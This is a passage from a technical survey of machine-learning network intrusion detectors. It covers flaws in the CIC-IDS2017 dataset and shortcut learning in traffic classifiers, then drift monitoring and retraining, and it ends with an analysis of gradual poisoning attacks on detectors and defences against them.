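There is also no agreed version of CIC-IDS2017 to test on. In *Evaluating ML-based anomaly detection across datasets of varied integrity*, Pekar and Jozsa (2024) report that refined versions still contain anomalies. In *Towards Reproducible Network Traffic Analysis*, Holland, Mittal and colleagues (2022) compared five studies based on the dataset and found that no two had used the same flows. The number of benign flows ranged from 80,000 to about 454,000, compared with 2.27 million in the original. Some studies merged attack classes and others dropped them, so a gap between two published scores may come entirely from differences in the data rather than in the detectors.

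### Near-duplicates on both sides of the split

An attack tool sends much the same traffic thousands of times. Suppose a test flow has k near-identical copies elsewhere in the recording, and a random 75% of all flows go into the training set. The chance that at least one copy ends up there is

1 − 0.25ᵏ

which is 75% for a single copy and 99.9% for five. A model can then score well by remembering its training flows, a form of data leakage.

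The leftover flows in CIC-IDS2017 are an extreme case, because a two-packet flow can vary little. Engelen and colleagues found that the random forest distinguished the leftovers of different attacks by four features, including header length and the initial TCP window size. These values reflect the software behind each attack, not its purpose. Without the leftovers, scores for some classes fell, and the botnet score dropped from 0.60 to 0.53. Engelen and colleagues take this as a sign that the forest had memorised the leftovers.

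### Addresses, ports and hidden identifiers

The published CIC-IDS2017 files include each flow's addresses, ports and start time. Since the institute assigned the labels by address and time, the label y is close to a known function of these columns:

y = g(source address, destination address, time)

A model that receives these features can reproduce the labelling rule and ignore everything else about the traffic. Engelen and colleagues recommend removing all of them before training, though they call the use of the destination port debatable. The port identifies the service under attack, which can be a real clue, but in a staged recording it may also identify the attack.

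*The Sweet Danger of Sugar* (Zhao, Dettori and colleagues, 2025) showed that removing the obvious columns may not be enough for classifiers of encrypted traffic. One such classifier, ET-BERT, adapts the language model BERT to packets. In this test, it had to identify which of 120 websites a single packet belonged to. Accuracies of 97% were surprising because the payload is encrypted, and a good cipher leaves no pattern to learn from.

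The explanation is that packet headers can reveal which connection a packet belongs to. TCP numbers the bytes it sends, starting from a random value, so packets from one connection have sequence numbers close to each other and usually far from those of any other connection. TCP timestamps also cluster by connection. If a random split puts packets from the same connection in both the training and test sets, the model can match a test packet to its connection and thus to the website.

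| Test of ET-BERT on 120 websites | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Packets split at random | 97.4% |
| Same model, sequence numbers and timestamps randomised in the test packets | 19.5% |
| Model trained and tested without these fields | 52.2% |
| Each flow kept entirely in training or entirely in test | 28.0% |

The second row is the most direct evidence that the model depended on the shortcut, but it may exaggerate that dependence because the model was not trained on randomised values. Even without those fields, a random split leaves some leakage, which may be why the third row is higher than the fourth. Zhao and colleagues discarded training data in the flow-level test to balance the classes, which probably explains part of the fall to 28.0%.

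Four other published models scored between 71% and 98% under the random split, but between 37% and 44% when no flow was divided between training and test. The models did better when given several packets from a flow. One, netFound, reached 90.8% this way, also without sharing flows between training and test, so shortcuts of this kind don't explain every high score.

Keeping each flow whole when splitting the data does not remove identifiers that many flows share, such as IP addresses. On the 120 websites, a random forest had an F1 of 78% with IP addresses and 39% without them. In a second task, distinguishing malware traffic from that of benign applications, all six models that Zhao and colleagues tested reached at least 97.6% even when flows were kept whole. The task may be easy, or the models may have relied on a trace that the malware's controlled environment left on all its traffic, which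 splitting by flow would not remove.

The earlier Trustee method, by Jacobs and colleagues, looks for shortcuts in a trained model by explaining its predictions with a decision tree. An analyst can see from the tree which fields decide a classification and judge whether they make sense. According to Zhao and colleagues, Jacobs and colleagues used the method to show that network security models can learn shortcuts. When the suspect field is already known, removing it is simpler. *When Handshakes Go Dark* (2026) compares encrypted-traffic classifiers only after removing the server name from every method's input, because that name can appear unencrypted at the start of a connection.

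### Attacks staged with one tool at one time

Cleaning the data can't add variety to the attacks it contains. Engelen and colleagues found no record of whether the institute had varied the settings of its attack tools, and they warn that a detector trained on attacks from one configuration may not recognise attacks from another.

Hulk, a denial-of-service tool, is the worst example. It accounts for 41% of the malicious flows in the original dataset. It is meant to occupy a web server by holding connections open for about two minutes, but the outdated version that the institute used signalled the server to close each one, which made the attack ineffective. The random forest detected Hulk with an F1 of 0.99 in every version of the data, which shows that it can recognise a broken tool but is little evidence that it would detect a working attack. Other datasets apparently have the same problem.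 *Network Intrusion Datasets* (Goldschmidt and Chudá, 2025) cites work by Catillo and colleagues in which many denial-of-service attacks in public datasets failed to do any harm or depended on unrealistic server settings.

Staging each attack in its own time slot creates more possible shortcuts, because a detector can learn from anything else that changed on the network during that slot, such as the amount of background traffic.

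### Earlier warnings

Sommer and Paxson observed in 2010 that operators were reluctant to use machine-learning anomaly detectors despite years of research. According to Goldschmidt and Chudá's summary, Sommer and Paxson attributed this to differences between intrusion detection and the fields where machine learning had succeeded. Errors do far more harm in intrusion detection, because one missed intrusion can be a disaster and false alarms use up analysts' time. Traffic varies enormously, which makes "normal" hard to learn. Detectors also face a semantic gap, since an unusual flow is not necessarily a harmful one. Sound evaluation is difficult too, partly for lack of good public data. A laboratory recording can hide the other difficulties, because its benign traffic is unusually regular and detection errors on it do no harm.

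Goldschmidt and Chudá think most of this still holds, but they question whether data are still scarce. They found 89 public datasets and argue that researchers are largely unaware of which ones exist and how to use them properly.

Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2022), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, checked 30 papers from leading security conferences for common errors, including inaccurate labels, leakage from test data, spurious correlations, weak baselines and tests run only in the laboratory. They found that such errors were widespread and showed that the errors can produce unrealistic results. McFadden and colleagues did a similar review for reinforcement learning.

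Recent studies follow some of this advice. Zhao and colleagues compared their pre-trained model with simple baselines and reported that a random forest beat it on the 120 websites, with an F1 of 78% against the pre-trained model's 64%.

### What a sound test needs

Training and test sets should not share sessions, and preferably not time periods either. Of eight earlier traffic models that Zhao and colleagues reviewed, four split the data by packet, which can put one session in both sets, three kept flows whole, and one did not make its method clear. Goldschmidt and Chudá warn that ignoring time order inflates scores, and that many datasets have no official split, so users invent their own. The long-running studies of the Japanese recordings did split by time. CIC-IDS2017 is hard to split this way because a cut at any date puts most attack types entirely on one side.

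The test also needs a fixed false-positive rate. Researchers would set the threshold so that, say, 0.01% of benign flows outside both the training and test sets exceed it, then report the detection rate for each type of attack. Precision is a poor substitute because it depends on the share of attacks in the data, which is about 20% in CIC-IDS2017. The detector from the earlier base-rate example, with a precision of only 0.1%, would reach 96% on this dataset. Fixing the false-positive rate seems to be the least common practice in recent work. Zhao and colleagues recommend accuracy and an F1 averaged over classes, whereas *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* at least reports a false-positive rate with its detection rate.

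Only test data from a second network is free of accidental patterns that run through an entire recording. Even then, a lower score could mean either that the detector had learned a shortcut or that the attack looks different on that network. Distinguishing the two requires examining which features the model uses, as Hakim and colleagues did with their decision tree.

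## Noticing that traffic has changed

Operators cannot rely on a detector's error rate to notice that traffic has changed, because the correct labels for flows arrive late or never. Analysts mostly examine alerts, so they learn about false alarms but rarely about missed attacks. Checking a random sample of all traffic helps little because attacks are so rare. On the earlier network, with 100 malicious flows among 10 million a day, an analyst who examined 100 random flows a day would find an attack about once in 1,000 days. Most drift monitors, the programs that watch for distribution shift, therefore look for changes in the features x and the scores s(x), which can be measured without an analyst.

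### Comparing two windows of traffic

The simplest monitor stores a reference window of flows, usually from the training period, and compares it with a recent window. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this for one feature at a time. Let F_ref(v) be the share of reference flows whose value is at most v, and F_new(v) the same share for recent flows. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two:

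D = maxᵥ |F_ref(v) − F_new(v)|

If 60% of the reference flows last less than a second but only 45% of the recent ones do, D is at least 0.15. The monitor raises an alarm when D exceeds a threshold, set so that chance alone would trigger an alarm in, say, 5% of comparisons. With 1,000 flows in each window, the threshold is about 0.06. With a million, it is about 0.002, so the monitor will report changes too small to matter to any detector. Testing many features also adds false alarms. If 50 independent features each have a 5% chance of raising a false alarm, the chance that at least one does is 92%.

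The test can also miss a change in how features combine. Suppose long flows used to carry a lot of data and short flows little, and now the reverse is true. The separate distributions of duration and size may be exactly as before. Maximum mean discrepancy can detect this change because it compares all the features together. It measures how much more alike flows from the same window are than flows from different windows. A permutation test then shuffles flows between the windows many times and counts how often the shuffled windows differ by at least as much as the real ones. *Learn to Adapt* (2022) uses both methods as part of a baseline on network data, with drift injected by leaving some classes out of the training data so that they appear only in the test data.

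Han, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Anomaly Detection in the Open World*, apply a permutation test to an anomaly detector's scores instead of its inputs. Raw scores often bunch together, so their system, OWAD, first converts each score to a rank. The rank is the share of known benign flows that would raise an alarm if the threshold were set at that score. If traffic has not changed, the ranks of benign flows spread evenly between 0 and 1. OWAD compares histograms of old and new ranks, and a large difference indicates a shift. It then selects a small set of recent flows that account for most of the difference, and analysts label only those. Manual labelling is necessary because the recent window may contain attacks, and a wave of intrusions can change the histogram in much the same way as a new business application.

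A monitor that compares each week only with the week before may never react to a slow change. Michel and colleagues account for this by scoring each feature's stability on both the distance between successive periods and the total divergence from the first period. They use the score to choose features before training, not to raise alarms. Some of their candidate features describe the graph of connections between machines, such as its communities (groups of closely connected machines) and its spectrum (the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes the connections). The idea is that a scan has to create new connections, however the attacker shapes the individual packets.

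Michel and colleagues tested the selected features on UGR16, a recording of an internet provider's traffic, without updating the models. In the last test interval of one scenario, the stable features scored 0.60 on a measure of how well detection performance lasts, against 0.52 for community features and 0.38 for ordinary NetFlow features. Stable features reduce the need to detect changes in traffic, but a feature that was stable in one recording may not stay stable.

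### Distances in a learned representation

Distances between flows become less informative as the number of features grows, because the data become sparse and most flows are far from each other. Some monitors therefore use a neural network, called an encoder, to compress each flow into a short list of numbers, its latent representation z, and measure distances between these representations.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *CADE*, train the encoder on labelled flows with two aims. It must be possible to reconstruct a flow from z, and flows with the same label should be close together while flows with different labels are at least a set distance apart. CADE then finds the centre of each class i and the median distance d̃ᵢ of its training flows from that centre. A new flow at distance dᵢ gets the score

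Aᵢ = |dᵢ − d̃ᵢ| / MADᵢ

where MADᵢ is the median amount by which the training distances differ from d̃ᵢ, multiplied by a constant. Dividing by it allows larger distances in classes that are more spread out. CADE flags the flow as drifting if Aᵢ is above 3.5 for every class.

To explain why it flagged a flow, CADE replaces a small set of the flow's feature values with those of a typical flow from the nearest class, choosing replacements that bring the flow close to the centre of that class. For one attack, Infiltration, these replacements reduced the average distance to the centre from 11.7 to 2.3, so an analyst could see which features had made the flows unusual.

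Yang and colleagues tested CADE on network traffic from CSE-CIC-IDS2018, using benign traffic and three types of attack. They injected drift by leaving each attack out of training in turn. On average, 98% of the flows CADE flagged belonged to the omitted attack, and it detected 93% of that attack's flows. An ordinary autoencoder, which ignores labels, detected 99%, but only 61% of its flags were correct.

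CADE's precision is high partly because the new attack made up at least a quarter of the test flows, judging by the class sizes. If its share was 30%, CADE wrongly flagged about 0.8% of the familiar flows. The same rate would produce about 80,000 false flags a day on the 10-million-flow network. CADE is also designed mainly to find new classes, rather than known attacks that gradually change their behaviour.

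Zha, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Latent Manifold*, built a monitor that needs no labels for the new traffic. Their system, DriftXpert, reuses the encoder of the deployed detector and groups the historical flows into clusters by z. It then calculates two indicators from D, the squared distance of a flow from its cluster centre. The first, which they call a confidence interval, is really an upper limit on distance, set from the historical flows:

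CI = mean(D) + α · SD(D)

The second is the outlier ratio, the share of recent flows beyond this limit divided by the share of historical flows beyond it. Zha and colleagues tested it on real drift in a large company's traffic from early 2026. In the cluster that changed most, 18.7% of recent flows (1,926 of 10,326) were outliers, compared with 0.9% of historical ones (39 of 4,265), which gives a ratio of 20.4.

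This ratio can overstate drift. Zha and colleagues regard any value above 1 as evidence of drift, but the ratio for two windows of unchanged traffic would exceed 1 about half the time by chance. They also set α where the ratio peaks, which favours finding a difference. The ratio can also become huge when historical outliers are rare. In a test with injected drift, one cluster reached 297 because it had a single historical outlier.

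In another test with injected drift, they measured how well the system identifies individual drifted flows when only part of the traffic changes. Accuracy was 81%, and recall and precision, each averaged over drifted and unchanged flows, were 84% and 50%. Since very few flows had drifted, these figures imply that the system flagged about 19% of the unchanged flows and that only about one flag in 700 was correct. In the company's network, it flagged 1,357 of 42,875 sampled flows (3.2%) from the second month. Zha and colleagues present this as less work for analysts, who would only need to label the flagged flows. But at the same rate, the system would still flag more than 300,000 flows a day on the 10-million-flow network.

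### Rejecting individual predictions

A monitor can also check each prediction separately. If a flow looks too unlike the training data, the system withholds the classifier's prediction and passes the flow to an analyst. Yang and colleagues explain why the classifier's own confidence is a poor guide to whether a flow is unfamiliar. Its probabilities for the known classes must add up to one, so they only show how well each class fits compared with the others. A completely new attack may be labelled a port scan with 99% confidence because it resembles the other known classes even less.

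Transcend, a system by Jordaney and colleagues, instead compares the flow with other members of a single class. It starts from a non-conformity measure, a number that is higher the more unusual a flow is for that class. The conformal method calculates this number for the new flow and for n calibration flows known to belong to the class. If k of the calibration flows are at least as unusual as the new one, the p-value is

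p = (k + 1) / (n + 1)

If 4 of 999 calibration flows are at least as unusual as the new flow, the new flow's p-value is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.005. The 1 added to each count is the new flow itself. If the new flow comes from the same distribution as the calibration flows, it is equally likely to fall at any position when all 1,000 are ranked by how unusual they are, so a p-value of 0.005 or less occurs at most 0.5% of the time.

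An operator who rejects every prediction with p ≤ 0.005 will therefore reject about 0.5% of familiar flows, or 50,000 a day on the network with 10 million daily flows. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration flows, so to reject only 0.01% the operator needs at least 9,999 calibration flows. The guarantee limits only false rejections, and it holds only while familiar traffic stays the same. Whether a new attack gets a low p-value depends on the non-conformity measure.

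*Transcending Transcend* (2020) gives the method a formal basis and presents an extended version, Transcendent, that needs much less computation. Its tests use malware, not network traffic. Michel and colleagues note that the paper also found that the original rejection thresholds were miscalibrated.

Yang and colleagues tested Transcend on network traffic, using the same three left-out attacks as for CADE. Its average precision was 0.64 and its average recall 0.67, with standard deviations of 0.45 and 0.47. With only three attacks, those figures are consistent with near-perfect results on two and complete failure on the third. The failure probably arose because Yang and colleagues used the classifier's own probability as the non-conformity measure, so an attack that the classifier confidently mistakes for a known class gets an ordinary p-value. Another measure might have caught it, so the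 result is weak evidence against conformal rejection in general.

### What a monitor cannot detect without labels

All of these monitors compute their alarms from the features x of incoming flows, since the scores and latent representations are functions of x. If p(y | x) changes while p(x) stays the same, the monitor's inputs have the same distribution as before, so it is no more likely to raise an alarm than if nothing had changed. A better statistical test on the same inputs cannot help.

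For example, an intruder could redirect one of the nightly cloud backups described earlier to another account with the same provider. The flow record can stay exactly the same, so only someone who checks which account received the backup would know.

The opposite error is a false alarm about a harmless change. A browser update may move much of a company's web traffic from TCP to QUIC, a newer protocol that runs over UDP. This changes the protocol field in a large share of the flows, along with many packet sizes and durations, so a window comparison will almost certainly raise an alarm. But the traffic is as benign as before, and if the detector still gives it low scores, nothing needs fixing.

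Han and colleagues accept that they cannot observe a change in p(y | x) directly, so they monitor the detector's scores. This avoids alarms about changes in x that do not affect the scores, such as the browser update. They also claim that a change in p(x) alone does not reduce performance, but the earlier example of the video meetings shows that it can.

The size of an alarm is also a poor measure of how much worse a detector is performing. In the company data, the outlier ratio was 20.4, but a version of DriftXpert's detector trained only on the earlier traffic still caught 89% of attacks in the later traffic, compared with 95% in the earlier traffic, and its false-positive rate fell from 3.3% to 1.6%. An alarm is a good reason to label some recent flows, but it is hardly enough on its own to justify retraining.

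### Delay, and the use of injected drift

Measuring how quickly a monitor reacts requires knowing when the traffic changed. Costa, De Paola and colleagues (2026), in *REFINE*, point to a lack of labelled recordings of real networks with precise dates for drift. Their framework creates such dates by rearranging real traffic. It divides a recording into clusters, treats a group of similar clusters as familiar traffic, and brings in the rest on a schedule, with the most unusual flows first. Researchers can choose whether the change is sudden, gradual or recurring, how severe it is, and what share of the traffic is malicious. Because the timing is artificial, a monitor that reacts quickly in such a test may still be slow to notice an ordinary change in a working network.

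Drago, Lorusso and colleagues (2026), in *Online Framework for Intrusion Detection Systems with Explainable Concept Drift Detection*, also injected drift. They interleaved the training and test parts of NSL-KDD, a cleaned version of a dataset from 1999, and processed the result in batches of 1,000 records. The traffic changed suddenly around batch 65 and changed back around batch 85. They compared four monitors:

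- ADWIN and KSWIN watched the classifier's error rate, which requires the correct label of every record. KSWIN, based on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, reacted faster, but it raised a false alarm during the changed period when the classifier was a random forest.
- ADWIN-U used no labels and tracked a summary statistic of the features. It found the change after a slight delay, although its signal fluctuated a lot.
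- Drago and colleagues' own monitor, UME_CDD, also used no labels and tracked how much the classifier relied on each feature. It too detected the change.

The results appear as charts and descriptions, without a false-alarm rate or a detection delay measured in records. UME_CDD compares the scores of the latest seven batches with earlier ones, so it probably needs several thousand records from after a change to detect it. Drago and colleagues chose the window sizes by trial and error, to balance finding drift against avoiding false alarms. In a further test, ADWIN raised many false alarms on models that were retrained after every batch, partly because the constant updates made their error rates fluctuate.

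A drift monitor with a formal guarantee may still raise many false alarms. Under the definition that Michel and colleagues adopt, a monitor is valid if, with enough data, it raises alarms less often on unchanged streams than on changed ones. A monitor that raises alarms on 40% of unchanged streams and 41% of changed ones would be valid.

Tests on real drift avoid the artificial timing but measure the delay only roughly. Han and colleagues tested OWAD on the Kyoto honeypot traffic, with one check a year from 2011 to 2015. The company data in Zha and colleagues' study are divided by month, so a change on the second day of a month could go unnoticed for about four weeks.

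## Updating a detector, and how an attacker can corrupt the updates

A drift alarm indicates that traffic has changed, but operators have to update the detector to restore its performance. They choose recent flows, obtain labels for them, retrain, test the new model and replace the old one with it. Each step takes work and can fail in its own way. The new training data also come from live traffic, some of which an attacker may have sent.

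### When to retrain

The simplest policy is to retrain on a fixed schedule. This uses up labels even when the traffic hasn't changed, and if the traffic changes between updates, an outdated model keeps running until the next one. The random forest in the ten-year study of Japanese traffic lost half its detection rate within five months, so a yearly update would have been far too slow. Retraining from scratch also takes a lot of computing and storage, according to Horchulhack, Viegas and Santin (2026) in *A Reliable Stream Learning Model for Network Intrusion Detection Systems*.

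Retraining after each drift alarm saves effort only if alarms come when an update would help. Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues (2026), in *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion*, examined 250 alarms in simulated traffic streams and measured how much a new model would improve accuracy over the five windows after each alarm. The drift score had almost no correlation with this improvement (between −0.01 and +0.05). The current model's accuracy over the previous five windows had a correlation of about −0.7 with it, so updates helped most when the model had been doing badly. Part of this correlation is expected, because a less accurate model has more room to improve. Measuring recent accuracy also requires recent labels, which take the most effort to obtain of anything in an update.

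### Choosing flows and labelling them

Most of the new models in that study trained on 512 benign and 512 malicious flows. On the earlier 10-million-flow network, an analyst picking flows at random would have to examine about 51 million to find 512 attacks. In a simulation by Fernández-Barrios and colleagues, concentrating on flows that raised alerts cut the search by a factor of five to eight. But the detector already catches those attacks, so training on them does little to help it catch the ones it misses.

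In active learning, analysts label the flows that should improve the model most, usually those with scores near the threshold. This can miss a new attack if the model scores it as clearly benign, so it makes sense for analysts to label some random or unusual flows too. *Generative Active Adaptation for Drifting and Imbalanced Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) combines active learning with synthetic training data. This could ease the shortage of malicious flows, although synthetic flows are unlikely to resemble an attack that nobody has found yet.

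Horchulhack and colleagues also use the detector's confidence to choose which flows to label. Several classifiers score each flow, and the system rejects flows when confidence is too low. Experts label the rejected flows, and the classifiers learn from them in periodic updates without starting from scratch. Horchulhack and colleagues tested the system on a year of traffic, running it for up to three months without an update, and they report no significant loss of performance. Judging this result also requires knowing the share of rejected flows, because a system can raise its accuracy by rejecting more of the hard cases.

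### Training a model on its own labels

Self-training needs almost no manual labelling because the current model labels new flows and the next model learns from those labels. In *INSOMNIA*, Andresini, Pendlebury and colleagues (2021) present a continuously updated detector that estimates labels in this way to reduce analysts' work and uses active learning to shorten the delay before each update. To test it, they extended TESSERACT, a framework for evaluating malware detectors in time order, to network traffic. They conclude that a detector has to account for drift to be effective.

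Self-training works while the model still labels most new traffic correctly, but it can make concept drift worse. Suppose a new attack produces thousands of similar flows and the model labels 70% of them benign. The retrained model may then let all of them through, because "benign" is the majority label for flows of that kind. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues report that Kan and colleagues observed this kind of decline in a malware detector that retrained on its own unverified labels. *ADAPT* (2025) reports that its method for malware overcomes limitations of earlier self-training strategies and works well with active learning. These malware results may not carry over to network traffic.

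### Retraining without erasing old attacks

A neural network uses the same set of weights to detect every type of attack. If it trains only on recent flows, it adjusts those weights to reduce its loss on recent flows, which can raise its loss on older ones. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. For example, if port scans stop for six months, a few updates on data without scans may leave the network unable to recognise them when they return. A random forest retrained only on recent traffic has the same weakness, because it never sees the old attacks.

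Continual learning tries to add new knowledge while preserving the old. One common method, replay, stores a sample of old flows and mixes them into each update, so that the model minimises

(1 − λ) · L_new + λ · L_old

where λ is the weight of the old data. A high λ protects old knowledge but slows adaptation, and concept drift can make some of the stored labels wrong. Two recent systems limit what they store, as Fernández-Barrios and colleagues describe them. SPIDER learns from few labels within a fixed memory. SSF waits until a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test signals drift, then discards outdated samples from its memory and adds new ones that show the changed pattern.

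Replay did poorly in Fernández-Barrios and colleagues' own comparison. With 4,000 labelled flows per update, an even mix of old and new data gave accuracy 0.9 to 2.1 percentage points lower than new data alone on three benchmarks with drift. But old traffic gradually disappeared from their test streams, so a model gained little by remembering old attacks. A fair test of forgetting would need a stream in which old attacks reappear.

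An ensemble can avoid overwriting old knowledge by adding new models and keeping the old ones. *ENIDrift* (Wang, 2022) is one such ensemble, which builds new sub-classifiers from successive chunks of traffic, depending on how stable and accurate they are. Wang reports F1 improvements of up to 69.78% over earlier systems and 87.6% less running time, and says the system also worked in a field test with delayed and insufficient training data. The 69.78% is the largest F1 gain, so the typical gain was presumably smaller. Outdated models kept in an ensemble can also continue to influence its result.

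### Testing a new model before it replaces the old one

A new model can be worse than the current one, even after a real change in traffic. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues studied when this happens on CIC-IDS2017, UNSW-NB15 and TON_IoT. They measured balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to the detection rate t and the share of benign flows that the detector correctly passes:

BA = (t + 1 − f) / 2

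Each simulated stream had 100 windows of 128 flows. In runs with drift, the mix moved from old to new traffic over the first 80 windows. In runs without drift, the traffic stayed the same and the simulation proposed updates at random times. Two features of the comparison put the new models at a disadvantage in the early results, which suggested that replacing the model automatically could do serious harm.

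One was the preprocessing, which rescales every feature by its mean and spread in the training data, then condenses the features into eight numbers. The new models had to use the settings calculated for the old model from old traffic. They were also trained on only 512 flows per class, compared with 2,000 for the current model.

The table shows the effect of these disadvantages, as the change in balanced accuracy (in percentage points) compared with never updating.

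| Traffic and new model | Labels per proposed update | CIC-IDS2017 | UNSW-NB15 | TON_IoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift, old preprocessing | 1,024 | +6.31 | +1.39 | −4.95 |
| Drift, own preprocessing | 1,024 | +7.21 | +2.55 | +1.03 |
| No drift, own preprocessing | 1,024 | −1.70 | −0.65 | −0.24 |
| No drift, own preprocessing, 32-label check | 1,056 | −0.03 | −0.19 | 0.00 |
| No drift, own preprocessing, equal data | 4,000 | +0.19 | −0.02 | −0.01 |

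Once the new models had their own preprocessing, updates helped on all three datasets with drift. Without drift, the smaller models did some harm, but not when they were trained on as much data as the current model. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues acknowledge that this was to be expected, because the two models are then nearly interchangeable.

They therefore compared the two sizes under drift as well, keeping identical flows from appearing in both training and test data. The larger models did better by 0.53, 1.67 and 0.38 points. They raised fewer false alarms, while detection rates hardly changed. The false-positive rate was still about 28% on UNSW-NB15 and TON_IoT, far too high for practical use.

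For the check in the fourth row, analysts label 32 recent flows, and the new model replaces the current one only if it classifies them more accurately. A single flow changes balanced accuracy by about three points, so the check cannot reliably detect differences of half a point. It can catch a new model that fails badly, and such failures caused much of the loss in the early results. In one series of 30 runs on TON_IoT, the median loss was 2.4 points, but seven runs lost more than ten. The check had no average benefit once the new models had their own preprocessing and equal data. But equal data required 2,976 more labels per update than the smaller models did.

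When Fernández-Barrios and colleagues replayed real recordings in their original order, always replacing the model did no worse than never updating it in any of 13 tests. Checking the new model before replacing the old one sometimes reduced the gain. A model trained on the Wednesday of CIC-IDS2017 had a balanced accuracy of only 51.8% on the Friday, barely better than guessing. Automatic updates added 35.3 points, but only 27.6 when the new model was used only if it did at least as well as the old one on the check. On one UNSW-NB15 recording, where the old model still reached 82.9%, the same check raised the gain from 8.4 to 9.9 points. A stricter rule, which required statistical evidence that the new model was better, kept at most 9% of the improvement on the five CIC-IDS2017 replays. Thorough testing of a new model is therefore most useful while the current model still works, and can do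 harm when the current model has already failed.

### Gradual poisoning

In a poisoning attack, the attacker sends data intended to corrupt the detector's next update. The attacker only needs to be able to send traffic that the system will learn from, and does not need access to the stored training data.

In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) examined this threat to a detector based on principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the few patterns that explain most of the normal variation in traffic across a network's links, and the detector flags measurements that don't fit those patterns. An attacker who plans to flood one path can add traffic to it during training, so that large variation there becomes part of the normal pattern. In an earlier test by the same group on traffic from Abilene, a US research backbone, an average increase of 10% on the links along the path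 raised the share of missed attacks from 4% to 24%. The attacker can also start with a small amount and increase it from one training period to the next. Each new model then accepts slightly more than the last, and no week's traffic looks very different from the previous week's.

In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) calculated how far such an attack can go against a simpler detector. The detector represents normal traffic by a centre c, the average of its training points, and flags any point further than a radius r from c. Each point it accepts becomes training data and moves the centre slightly. Kloft and Laskov assume the worst case, in which the attacker always knows the current centre and radius. The attacker can then keep sending points just inside the radius, in the direction of the planned attack, to move the centre until the attack itself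 falls within the radius.

### Why a detector that forgets is easier to steer

Let D be the distance the centre has moved towards the attack, measured in radii, after the attacker has sent i points to a detector that started with n. If the detector keeps all its data, each new point counts for less than the one before, and

D ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

If it keeps only n points and drops an old one for every new one, each new point has the same weight, 1/n. When the detector drops the oldest point or a random one, the average effect is about the same as removing a copy of the current average, for which

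D = i/n

The attacker's effort therefore grows exponentially with the required shift in the first case but only in proportion to it in the second. With n = 10,000, the bounds give these numbers of injected points:

| Shift needed, in radii | Detector keeps all data | Detector keeps the last 10,000 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | about 2,000 | 1,800 |
| 1 | about 17,200 | 10,000 |
| 3 | about 191,000 | 30,000 |
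| 5 | about 1.47 million | 50,000 |

The difference is very large for distant attacks, but the first row is the most realistic. Kloft and Laskov tested real web requests against 20 types of exploit, and none required a shift of more than 0.18 radii. In one experiment with 250 training points, the attacker had to replace at most 35% of them. For attacks this close to normal traffic, keeping old data helps mainly because n becomes very large. On the 10-million-flow network, an attacker must inject 1.8 million flows to achieve a shift of 0.18 radii if the detector keeps one day of traffic, but about 720 million if it has kept a year.

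These figures assume that nobody else sends anything while the attack is under way. In practice, benign traffic keeps pulling the centre back. If the attacker supplies a share ν of the new points, the expected shift after i points (now counting benign ones too) is

E(D) = [1 − (1 − (1 − ν)/n)ⁱ] · ν/(1 − ν)

The bracket approaches 1 over time, so the shift can never exceed ν/(1 − ν) on average. To hide an attack that needs a shift of D, the attacker must control at least D/(1 + D) of the traffic. For the 20 exploits, this minimum ranged from 5.5% to about 15%. One exploit had a predicted minimum of 15.2%, and in a simulation the attack failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%. Controlling that much traffic would be hard on a busy site, but probably much easier on a server that few people use.

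The detector's memory n determines how quickly the attacker reaches the upper limit and how quickly the detector adapts to a legitimate change, but it does not affect the limit itself. When normal traffic moves to a new average, the centre completes 90% of the move after about 2.3n points, if the detector accepts the new traffic. The table compares two values of n on a network with constant traffic, for an attacker who sends 16% of the traffic and needs a shift of 0.179 radii.

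| Memory | Time to follow 90% of an honest change | Time to hide the attack |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 2.3 days | 3.3 days |
| 30 days | 69 days | 100 days |

Both times are proportional to n, so an operator who makes the detector adapt 30 times faster also lets the attacker finish 30 times sooner. The exact formulas apply only to this simple detector, but the conflict is more general, because an update rule that uses only features cannot distinguish a genuine change from one an attacker has staged. Labels from analysts help separate the two, but self-training removes that protection because the model under attack labels the attacker's flows.

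### Defences against poisoning

Kloft and Laskov recommend watching the false-positive rate on benign data held back from training. As the centre moves towards the attack, some benign points on the far side fall outside the radius. The detector rejects them, so they no longer pull the centre back and the attack speeds up. Under the proposed rule, the system returns to a safe earlier state and suspends updates if the false-positive rate exceeds a limit α. The upper limit on the average shift then becomes

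(ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α))

With 15% of the traffic and α = 0.5%, the attacker can achieve a shift of at most 0.182 radii, compared with 0.176 if the detector never rejected benign points. Kloft and Laskov suggest storing new data for a period such as 24 hours before the detector learns from it, so that the false-positive rate can be estimated reliably.

This delays adaptation by a day, and benign drift can also trigger the rule. A new business application may raise the false-positive rate above 0.5%, and the system would then suspend updates just when the detector needs to adapt to the new traffic. An attacker might also trigger the rule on purpose to keep an outdated model in place.

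Robust statistics reduce the influence of unusual points without suspending updates. If an attacker supplies 10% of the training values and makes them all extremely high, the median moves only to about the 56th percentile of the benign values, while the average can move much further. The protection fails once the attacker supplies half of the data. Robust statistics also slow adaptation, because a legitimate new service that makes up 10% of traffic has just as little influence on the median.

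Operators can also limit how far one update may move the model. With a limit of 0.01 radii a day, a patient attacker could still shift it by 0.18 radii in 18 days. Limiting the total distance from a model that analysts have verified would prevent this, but it would also block legitimate changes beyond the limit until analysts verify a new model.

Another safeguard is to test each new model on clean data, including known attacks, before deploying it. The test should measure detection as well as false positives, because the false-positive rate may hardly change if the attacker needs only a small shift. The test will still miss the poisoning if the attack the intruder plans to hide is unlike any in the test set. Wang reports that *ENIDrift* reached an F1 of 100% against an adversarial attack included in the evaluation, but a result on one attack chosen by the system's own designer is weak evidence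 about other attacks.

An attacker could also manipulate the test data by contributing flows to any sample of recent traffic. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues do not claim that their check protects against this. Data collected before the attack began would be safe, but they become outdated as the network changes.

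## How attackers alter traffic to avoid detection

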